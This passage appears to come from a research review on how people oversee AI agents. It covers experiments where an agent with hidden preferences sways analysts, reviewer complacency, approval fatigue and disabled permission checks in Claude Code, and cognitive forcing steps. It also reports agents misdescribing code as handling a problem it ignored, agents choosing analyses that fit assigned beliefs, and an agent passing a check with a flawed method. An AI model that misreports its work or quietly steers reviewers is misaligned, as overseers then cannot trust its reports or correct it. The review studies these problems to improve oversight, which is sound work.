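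The phrase "shared situational awareness" also causes confusion because Gupta and colleagues use it for people's awareness of AI agents and the agents' awareness of people. A team could score well on this measure because everyone knows what the agent is doing, even if the reviewers do not know what their human colleagues know.

Shi and colleagues chose their 86 papers to cover different kinds of arrangement, so the proportions don't describe the whole field. The papers were also hard to classify. Before resolving their disagreements, one pair of coders agreed on the human arrangement in nine of 16 papers and another pair in seven of 15. The exact counts are therefore less reliable than the general finding that "team" often refers to one person.

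The researchers also asked two language models to classify the papers twice each, using titles, abstracts where available and other search information. All four attempts agreed on the human arrangement for 59 papers, but 20 of those answers differed from the classification based on the full text. This was a hard test because the models had abstracts for only 40 of the 86 papers, but it shows how checkers who start from the same limited account can agree and still be wrong. A company that used several language models to check the agent's summary would face the same risk unless the models also examined the logs.

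### Evidence for the three claims

The experiments give some support to the claim that people in a group take their understanding from one source. Chiang's participants used the program's prediction to form their opinions and to settle disagreements. But the researchers learned this by exploring the chat logs and did not test how much of each person's understanding came from the program.

The claim that teams catch fewer errors has mixed support. Chiang's groups accepted more of the program's wrong predictions than individuals did, so adding reviewers may not prevent these errors. Natali's groups seem to have done the opposite on puzzles they had first tried to solve privately. Neither result shows that several reviewers catch fewer errors when an AI system leads the analysis than when they do it themselves.

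These experiments provide almost no evidence about whether each reviewer knows less when an AI system leads the analysis. The experiments with drone teams and video-game players measured performance, and Chiang tested how well people understood the program rather than the case. None of these researchers questioned each member separately about a case that an AI system had already analysed.

One experiment could test all three claims. Researchers could give some teams of engineers only the raw payment logs, and other teams the same logs plus an agent's report containing a planted error. They would question each engineer privately, let the teams talk, and then record which teams found the cause of the failure.

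## Experiments in which an AI system leads one reviewer's analysis

In the experiments most relevant to a single reviewer, an AI system does much of the analysis and a suitably trained person decides whether to accept its choices. These experiments show how far one reviewer's judgement moves towards the system's. This shift has to happen to each reviewer before a whole team can end up relying on the same source.

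### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

For *How AI Agents Shape Experts' Judgment Calls* (2026), Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gave analysts a realistic job and secretly controlled the AI agent's preferences. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing causes another. According to the Romanian news agency Mediafax, 50 of them worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8.

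They had to judge whether a fictional cooperative's advisory programme had made farms more productive, and recommend whether to expand it or end it. To do this, they decided how to measure productivity, how to compare farms, which farms the result should cover and how to weight the data. Each of these four decisions about method had two reasonable options. For example, an analyst could estimate the programme's effect on every farm in the cooperative or only on the farms that had enrolled. These estimates address different questions and can differ.

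For each decision, the researchers picked at random which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give it up if the evidence contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these preferences. If the agents had no influence, about half of the analysts' choices would have matched the favoured option by chance, but 86% did.

The agents therefore changed about 36 of every 100 decisions. Analysts would have picked the favoured option anyway in 50 of every 100 cases, so the 36 come from the other 50, where the agent pushed against the analyst's own inclination. If nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, the agent prevailed in about 72% of those cases. The influence was strong on all four decisions. Obozrevatel's *AI Is Quietly Manipulating Our Decisions* reports that the share of matching choices ranged from 81% on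 which farms to cover to 92% on how to measure productivity.

Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts justified at least one choice with an argument the agent had made earlier, sometimes in nearly the same words, but only 15% said where an argument came from. The others had not necessarily hidden or forgotten the source, since people seldom credit a tool for help with their work. However, 52% of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's, and Obozrevatel reports that the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others. Analysts who followed the agent closely were also about as confident as those who did not, so a manager could not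 have identified the most influenced analysts by asking them.

The same thing happens without AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices swayed the estate agents as much as the students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgement.

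### The final recommendation and the limits of the experiment

The agents had less influence on the analysts' final recommendations. When the agent favoured expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured something else. The researchers attribute this to analysts by then having numerical results and a threshold for success to compare them with. But those results depended on the four earlier decisions, so an agent could still affect the recommendation through choices of method that nobody revisited.

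The statistical evidence for this smaller effect is weak. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a 3.7% probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large, before adjusting for the analysts' characteristics. In the researchers' main analysis, which made that adjustment, the probability was 6.9%, above the usual 5% limit. Both figures count only differences in the expected direction, and counting differences in either direction would about double them.

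Both options were always defensible in this experiment, so following the agent was not an error. An analyst with no strong view who hears a sound argument for one method may reasonably adopt it, and the case for deferring to a better-informed source applies here too. The 86% therefore shows the agents' influence but does not measure how many mistakes the analysts would have missed. The researchers also did not test how well the analysts understood the farm data. They used one task and one model, and they deliberately gave the agents strong preferences, so an ordinary agent might sway people less.

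Another 11 analysts worked without an agent. Six of them made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used one. The median time was 90 minutes without an agent and 65 with one. The 11 had chosen to work without an agent and had less experience on average, and the researchers warn against attributing the differences to AI.

Another limitation is that a developer was studying its own product. Commercial interest is unlikely to explain the main finding, which does little to promote Claude. The comparison with the 11 self-selected analysts is more flattering to Claude and deserves little weight. Still, the same team wrote the agents' instructions, set the task and judged which options were reasonable, so the result would be more secure if outside researchers repeated it with other companies' agents.

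### When the agent frames the problem wrongly

An agent working alone sometimes has to choose between a sound option and a flawed one. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 AI models to write code for predictions in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In the child-welfare case, staff need to know how likely a child is to be reported again if the office takes no action on the current report. The records include many children who received help, which may have lowered their risk. A program trained on all the records can therefore rate a child as safe because similar children received help, and lead the office to withhold help from that child. One solution is to train the program only on cases in which the office took no action.

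Without a hint about this problem, none of the first six models dealt with it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. Five newer models did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the request specified what to predict, which assumption to make and which procedure to use, 99–100% of responses handled the problem correctly. But an analyst can only write such a request after working out the problem without the agent's help.

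More worryingly for reviewers, the newer models often described the problem in their explanation but did not deal with it in the code. This happened in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses without a hint. Some explanations stated the limitation, which would help a careful reader. Others wrongly described the code as estimating the right quantity. Someone who read only the explanation could see the problem mentioned and assume that the agent had dealt with it. Zhang and Coston did not test human reviewers, so it is unknown how many would make that assumption.

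Reviewers may also not see the analyses that an agent tried and discarded. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the same data and question but opposing beliefs, in subjects that included public health and political science. The agents reported different and often opposite conclusions. Logs of their work showed that, after exploring, they tended to select final analyses that fitted their assigned beliefs. Each final analysis could use standard methods and reproducible code and still be unusual among all those the agent might have reported. A reviewer who checked it line by line would not discover that it was unusual.

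### Written reasons

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, a Harvard Business School working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether reviewers judge an AI system's recommendation better when it comes with reasons. Their 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a competition for ideas in global health and made 3,002 decisions. Some worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

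Evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely than those without it to reach the decision it recommended, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. An earlier version of the paper found that, on criteria that called for personal judgement, evaluators followed recommendations that came with reasons 12 percentage points more often than those that didn't. The pattern held for both experts and non-experts.

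The researchers compared the decisions with in-depth expert evaluations of the same entries. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it, so following the recommendations was often sensible. Adding written reasons increased agreement but brought no further improvement, so the extra agreement was not a sign of better checking. The reasons may also have led evaluators to reject more of the promising entries.

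Evaluators who engaged more deeply with the recommendations on matters of judgement, as measured by their mouse movements, overruled them more often. This may mean that careful reading produces doubts, or that people who already have doubts read more carefully. The evaluators were also screening many entries quickly. The payment reviewers have one report and more time, so they might make better use of an explanation.

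### Better systems, less effort

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested how a reviewer's effort changes as an AI system improves. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes the experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters each assessed 44 CVs for a software engineering job. Some had no AI. The others each had a system that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate, and they knew its quality beforehand.

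Recruiters with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system. They spent more time on each application, checked the system's claims and learned its weaknesses, while those with the 85% system worked faster and delegated more. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was, so it was reasonable for those with the 85% system to put in somewhat less effort. But they reduced their effort so much that they lost the advantage of the better system.

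A hypothetical calculation for the payment agent shows how much more careful reviewers would have to be to make up for a less accurate agent. Suppose one agent is right in 85 of 100 cases and its reviewers correct none of its errors. A second agent is right in 75 cases, and its reviewers never overrule a correct report. The second agent's reviewers must correct ten of its 25 errors to match the first agent's results, and more than ten to exceed them. If the first agent's reviewers also correct some errors, the second agent's reviewers must correct still more.

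Dell'Acqua does not recommend buying worse systems. Reviewers might grow careless with a worse system too, once they got used to it. The recruiters reviewed only 44 CVs with their system, so the experiment does not show whether their vigilance would have lasted for months. It does give direct evidence that a more accurate system can lead individual reviewers to put in less effort, and in this case the combined result of recruiter and system was worse.

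### Confidence in wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of using intuition or deliberate thought. In three experiments, 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer.

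In the first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong, than people working without AI. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after it had made errors. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their results, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced accuracy.

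If those two effects did not depend on the chatbot's overall reliability, people would benefit on average as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time. A good system easily exceeds that rate, so although people gave up correct answers for wrong ones on some puzzles they could have solved themselves, the results do not show that people should avoid AI.

In another set of five experiments, by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, people could answer "I don't know". TecnoAndroid reports that the 3,132 participants received hints from an AI system, and that the hints were always wrong. People who saw the hints were much less likely to say "I don't know". Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence almost doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalizing wrong ones barely reduced the effect.

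"I don't know" is a useful answer in a review because it can prompt someone to investigate. If the database engineer says it about the cause of the payment failure, somebody will probably look further. If a fluent report replaces that uncertainty with a confident wrong answer, the team has the wrong cause and less reason to keep looking. But neither set of experiments used professionals reviewing cases in their own field, and people solving a puzzle on a screen have no logs to consult.

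### Where people look when AI guides them

None of these experiments measured situation awareness, but Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) came closer in *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* by tracking people's eyes. Thirteen participants searched the rooms of a computer game for victims while avoiding fire and finding keys to locked doors. Each had three trials of up to 15 minutes, two of them with an AI coordinator based on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants could press a key to get its directions in a chat window.

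With the coordinator, participants rescued more victims per step and scored about 267 more points per trial on average, but they did not save significantly more victims in total. The scoring rules may explain the difference. Participants earned 10 points for a live victim but lost 10 for picking up a decoy and 20 for picking up a dead victim. Pressing the key also showed them the victims' health for five seconds, information they did not have in the trial without AI. They may have scored more because they stopped wasting moves on dead victims. The experiment cannot separate the benefit of this extra information from the benefit of the coordinator's advice.

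Participants with the coordinator spent less time looking at the game and more time looking at the chat window. Some of this shift is unavoidable, because reading a message requires looking away from the game. They also looked at each spot more briefly, and their pupil size varied more, which the researchers take as a possible sign of greater mental effort.

Oveisi and Manjunatha divided the participants into experts and novices and found that, when participants had AI advice, experts kept looking at the game more than novices did. Experts' eyes also moved around more in those trials. They describe this as a "verification loop", in which experts check the advice against the scene, while novices rely on it more passively.

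This interpretation goes further than the data. The "experts" were participants whom a computer had grouped by their scores on tests of visual attention, not experienced rescuers, so the result may be about people who are good at tracking objects on a screen. Experts and novices did not differ significantly in how much AI increased their time on the chat window or improved their performance. The researchers also never asked participants what was happening in the game or had the coordinator give deliberately wrong advice. Looking longer is consistent with checking, but the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had inspected them missed more defects than the other students, even though they searched as thoroughly.

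The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used it. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but the result suggests that even the best reviewers can do worse with an aid.

### Can a reviewer improve on the AI system?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small difference.

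The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI system helped people on tasks they did better than the system, but adding a person made the result worse on tasks the system did better. Combining the two also tended to make results worse on tasks that required a decision, and worked better on tasks that involved creating something. The meta-analysis found no significant benefit from explaining the AI system's output to people, which agrees with the result for the 228 evaluators.

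Most of these experiments gave people a well-defined question with a known answer, so even an organisation that cares only about average accuracy should be careful about concluding from them that it should remove the reviewer once its system is good enough. A reviewer may be worth having for rare, serious failures that hardly affect the average, or because somebody has to answer for the decision.

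The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before today's agents, but later research with a stronger model found a similar problem. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. These doctors lost accuracy by using the model too little, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants lost it by accepting wrong answers. Simply encouraging staff to trust AI more, or less, will therefore make one of these problems worse.

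GPT-4 is now several generations old. In the meta-analysis, adding a person made the result worse on tasks where the AI outperformed people. As models improve, they will presumably outperform people on more of the tasks that organisations ask people to check. The agents in Anthropic's experiment were much more capable than GPT-4, but the experiment had no single right answer and did not test an agent working alone, so it cannot show whether the analysts improved the agents' work.

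### Three reviewers with the same agent

All these experiments tested people one at a time. They are evidence that an AI system can change what a reviewer chooses, how hard they work and how confident they feel. But what several reviewers know between them depends on whether the system changes them all in the same direction.

Suppose the payment agent begins by asking which component broke. That question points to an expired certificate but not to the afternoon's update, which worked exactly as its programmers intended. Without the agent, the network engineer would probably have started with the servers, the database engineer with the connection counts and the manager with the day's changes. They would have come to the meeting with different possible causes and had to go back to the logs to decide between them. With the agent's report, all three start from the list of broken components, confirm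 that the certificate expired and find nothing to disagree about.

The figures from Anthropic's experiment give a rough idea of how quickly such differences could disappear. In a hypothetical case, the three reviewers each make four choices about how to analyse the failure, and each choice has two reasonable options. Alone, each reviewer is equally likely to pick either option, but with the agent, each picks the agent's preferred option 86% of the time.

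| | No agent | One agent, same preference for all |
|---|---|---|
| All three choose the same option on one decision | 25% | 64% |
| At least one reviewer chooses differently | 75% | 36% |
| All three choose the same option on all four decisions | 0.4% | 17% |

All three reviewers would usually agree on any given decision if they used the agent, but without it at least one would probably take a different approach. The calculation assumes that the reviewers do not talk to each other and that the agent sways each of them separately. If they also influenced each other, they might agree even more often, although a good discussion could also lead them to reconsider the option that the agent had argued against.

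In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers varied the agents' preferences at random, so the analysts did not show this uniformity. One analyst's agent argued for measuring every farm, while another's argued for measuring only enrolled farms. If each payment reviewer had a separate agent with a random preference, the chance that all three would agree on a decision would be 25%, the same as with no agent, even though each reviewer would be just as easily led. Companies normally give everyone the same agent, and even separate teams may use models with the same preferences. Obozrevatel reports that the researchers worry such teams could reach conclusions that look independent but are not.

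Reviewers can choose the same option without knowing the same things. All three could accept the certificate explanation while two of them still held facts that contradicted it, as in a hidden-profile task. The team would no longer disagree, but it would still have the facts it needed to find the real cause, and one question in the meeting might be enough to get those two reviewers to share them.

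## Observation of people overseeing AI agents at work

People who oversee AI agents in their jobs do it for months, usually with nobody watching, whereas people in an experiment know that someone is studying them and mostly finish within an hour or two. The evidence about oversight at work comes partly from usage records kept by the companies that sell the agents, and partly from researchers who have interviewed users or joined them at work.

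### Approving nearly everything

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an older post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company reported 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

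Neither approval rate proves that users are careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97 of every 100 were harmless. The rise from 93% could mean that users had relaxed or that the agent was proposing fewer bad commands. The 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude Code shows users for approval is more telling, because it shows that users will push back on some things. But a user may reject a sound plan just to add a feature, and has no such reason to refuse a routine command.

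Anthropic also ran a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% may overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach their fiftieth request. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because five out of six testers approved the dangerous command early on.

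Many users avoid permission requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Their settings at least show that nobody is approving each step, whereas a user who approves every request without reading it leaves a record that looks like careful supervision.

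### Watching the agent or ignoring it

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops working.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Users may be paying less attention because they have come to trust the agent, as the theory of complacency predicts. Or they may have stopped approving each action so that they can watch the whole job and intervene when it goes wrong. Anthropic favours the second explanation and takes the extra interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring".

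The interruptions are weaker evidence of monitoring than they seem. A user who approves each command can stop the agent by refusing one, but a user who has switched approvals off has to interrupt. Interruptions should therefore rise as users switch approvals off, even if they are no more alert. Suppose that in 100 turns a new user receives 300 permission requests, refuses 3% of them (nine) and interrupts five times, for a total of 14 interventions. An experienced user who receives no requests and interrupts nine times in the same number of turns has interrupted nearly twice as often but intervened less.

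Many interruptions are also unrelated to catching mistakes. Anthropic had its own model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users stopped the agent because they already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

In a footnote, Anthropic offers two more explanations for the pattern. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and the product's default settings push new users towards approving each step. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The comparison of approvals covers people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February had averaged about five a day. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more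 restrained interpretation of the same figures, saying that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Researchers would need to know whether users interrupt when the agent is going wrong, and how often they let it continue when it is, to decide between the two readings. They could follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty, record which files they open, and occasionally ask them what the agent is doing and why. A product change that Anthropic announced in August 2026 could also help. An automated check would replace most permission requests by default for new sessions on several plans. If new users interrupt as often under this default as experienced users did before it, the earlier rise probably came from the settings rather than better judgement.

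In February, Anthropic described experienced users as active monitors and argued against rules that would require people to approve every action. In August, it described users as clicking through requests by reflex and argued for replacing the requests with its own automated check. Both descriptions can be true, since people can ignore small requests and still watch the overall result. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both, however, because each supports a product that interrupts its users less.

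People also seem to supervise agents less on harder work. Among requests that reached Anthropic's models through other companies' software, people had some involvement in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly compensates. But an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask, so the payment agent would not have asked about the certificate.

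### People plan and the agent carries out

In ordinary use, people lead some of the work themselves. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and classified them by who had made them. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. They made only about 20% of the decisions about carrying out the work, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

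In most of these sessions, the person framed the problem, which an AI system leading the analysis would do itself. The person is most likely to lose track while the AI carries out the work. Each instruction set off about ten actions and produced about 2,400 words of output on average, and a typical session had four such rounds, for a total of nearly 10,000 words.

The division between planning and execution suits building software better than finding out why something failed. If the manager in the payment failure asked for the cause and specified what evidence would settle it, the manager would have made most of the planning decisions. But the agent would still choose which logs to search, and that choice could determine whether it blamed the certificate or the update. In Anthropic's experiment with analysts, the agents' influence was strongest on choices of method like this one.

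People may also have less control over the planning than the 70% suggests. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35% of cases) is to offer the user a choice between approaches. The classifier may count the user's choice as a planning decision, even though the agent proposed all the options. The researchers checked some of the classifications against automatic records and found that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes, but this does not test whether the classifier correctly identified who made a decision. The analysis also leaves out sessions that run without a person taking part, which are a substantial share of use.

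Knowledge of the subject seems to help people when something goes wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with an expert user ended in verified success, compared with 4% of those with a novice. Novices gave up in 19% of such sessions, and everyone else in 5–7%. However, the model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. People who catch errors are therefore more likely to be rated as experts, so it is unclear how much of their success came from what they already knew. Expert users also received about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with 600 for novices, so the people best able to check the agent's work had the most to read.

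### What developers say they check

Usage records show when people stopped an agent but not what they were thinking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most of the developers had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

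These developers were experienced users, but they rarely followed an agent while it worked, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. The developers had less to watch than many users, though, because they tended to give their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They limited what it could delete, divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and argued with the agent about the plan. One developer sometimes wrote the central part of the code to show the agent what they wanted. This is a form of active awareness, because developers have to think about how the parts of a solution fit together before they see a finished one. This early oversight is also consistent with Anthropic's finding that users reject far more plans than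 commands.

After the agent finished, the developers used shortcuts to review its work, including relying on the agent's plan and on passed tests, the two that Mitchell and colleagues cite. Tests are a useful check, but they cover only what somebody thought to test. The update that caused the payment failure could have passed every test its programmers wrote.

The developers also skimmed summaries and parts of the code for anything odd, and trusted the agent more when they knew less themselves. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. It would have been just as reassuring if two agents had both noticed the expired certificate.

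Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as a necessary adaptation to more output than anyone can read, not as laziness. That is fair to the developers, but necessary shortcuts can still miss errors, and the researchers did not measure how many they missed. Not everyone used the shortcuts all the time. One developer insisted on reading and approving every line of serious work, because colleagues in meetings make decisions that depend on the author knowing exactly how the code works. Other developers relaxed their checks for prototypes and demonstrations, where a mistake would matter little.

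### A right answer from the wrong method

Passi and Singh (2026) report in *The Oversight Fallacy* that checking the final result can miss a faulty method. In fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing how well AI agents handled ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin only because that fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the agent passed. The team found the mistake only when it examined how the agent had reached its answer.

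Another risk was an error of one video frame. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame. The program still runs and the graph still looks plausible.

The lead researcher could quickly notice some other errors by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs should alternate when the fly walks, so if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check relies on his own knowledge of how flies walk, so it works whatever the agent has written. The database engineer could check the payment report similarly, by asking whether an expired certificate would make open connections climb to their limit.

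Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four components: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. They found that the builders of the agents they observed emphasised intervention and neglected knowledge and observation, even though intervention depends on the other three components. It is easier to add a pause button than to explain what an agent has done. They describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. A user could have stopped the system at any point, but would have had to read all the messages to know whether to stop it.

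The biologists and computer scientists in this laboratory were looking for the agents' failures, yet even they examined the records afterwards instead of watching continuously. People who only want a result will probably look less closely, so the cases show that experts can find such errors but not how often ordinary users do. Samir Passi also took part in the interview study and co-wrote Mitchell's paper, so the three works are not fully independent.

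### Who still understands the work

None of these researchers tested what people knew about the work they had overseen, but developers do say they understand it less well. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that their understanding of the agent's code was "very surface level", and described spending a long time on a change as small as a font size. *Hedwig* (2026), which proposes a new way to supervise coding agents, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Twelve worried about losing their understanding of their code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. These concerns come from a small group and don't show that any knowledge was lost.

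There is even less evidence about whether colleagues share what they know. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and conducted 53 interviews. Some said they now went to Claude first with questions they would once have asked a colleague, and that they had fewer chances to collaborate with or mentor others.

Asking a colleague a question also gives that colleague information. If the database engineer asks which servers carry payments, the network engineer learns that somebody suspects a server fault and may mention that the server with the expired certificate was idle. If the database engineer asks the agent instead, the answer may be quicker and just as accurate, but the network engineer never hears the question. A team could therefore lose shared awareness even while each member gets better answers. Anthropic's interviews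 make this plausible, but nobody counted the conversations or compared what colleagues knew before and after they began using the agent. The interviewees also work for an AI company and may use AI more than most people do.

### Colonoscopy after a period with AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how doctors performed without AI after they had got used to it. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI tool at the end of 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the live video of the patient's bowel. The doctors used it in some examinations but not in others.

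The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with a drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the tool caused the drop, because other things may also have changed. The later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The doctors may have been more hurried or tired, since the total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the later period, they found adenomas in only about 25% of the examinations with AI, although such tools have usually raised detection in randomised trials. This could be a sign of a change in the patients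 or the workload, but the difference from the earlier 28.4% is small enough to be chance. Comparing the results with those of similar centres that had no AI over the same months would have addressed many of these objections.

If the tool did cause the drop, the doctors may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time to lose an ability built up over thousands of examinations, but it may be long enough to form that habit. The habit might disappear after a few weeks without the tool, whereas a lost skill would take practice to recover. The researchers did not follow the doctors long enough to tell which it was.

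## Trials of ways to make each reviewer think before following the AI

The Polish doctors may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark a growth. One remedy is to make people reason before they see the machine's answer, or before they can accept it. Designers call an interface step that does this a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one.

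### Judging first, waiting and asking

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forcing steps on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the plain designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants either recorded their own choice before they saw the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

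| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Plain explanation | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps helped people catch more of the AI's errors, but people with no AI did much better still on the same meals. Over all the meals, the forcing steps made no significant difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants chose correctly about 72% of the time with a plain explanation and 67% with a forcing step. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the forcing steps also made people doubt more of the AI's correct suggestions.

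Whether that trade-off is worthwhile again depends on which mistakes do more harm. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that average gains can hide rare but severe failures, so a company would have to score the two kinds of mistake separately to judge the trade-off.

The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. The students who solved logic puzzles with a chatbot all answered privately first, so that experiment can't isolate the effect of that step either. Judging first has the advantage over a wait of leaving a record of what the reviewer thought before the AI system had any influence. But it can also take much longer, because an engineer might need an hour in the logs to form a view worth recording, whereas anyone can guess an ingredient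 in seconds.

The evidence is mixed for the claim, often repeated in later papers, that people dislike the designs that help them most. Participants rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex, but liked and trusted them only slightly less, and those differences could have been due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system they had used more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

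Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The half who enjoyed it more gained more from the forcing steps but liked and trusted those designs significantly less. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier research, describes a later experiment that fits this pattern. Three forcing steps failed to reduce bias among 373 people who made psychiatric violence-risk decisions with AI recommendations, particularly those with a low need for cognition. A company that relies on such steps may therefore get careful reviews only from people who already enjoy thinking hard.

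### Questions about an AI-written plan

Reviewers of an AI-led analysis have to judge the whole method as well as the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Each task came with an AI-written plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps.

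Participants rated how ready the work was, and one group then just clicked "Proceed". A second group first had to pick a step of the plan and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third had to name the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed, and a fourth answered both sets of questions.

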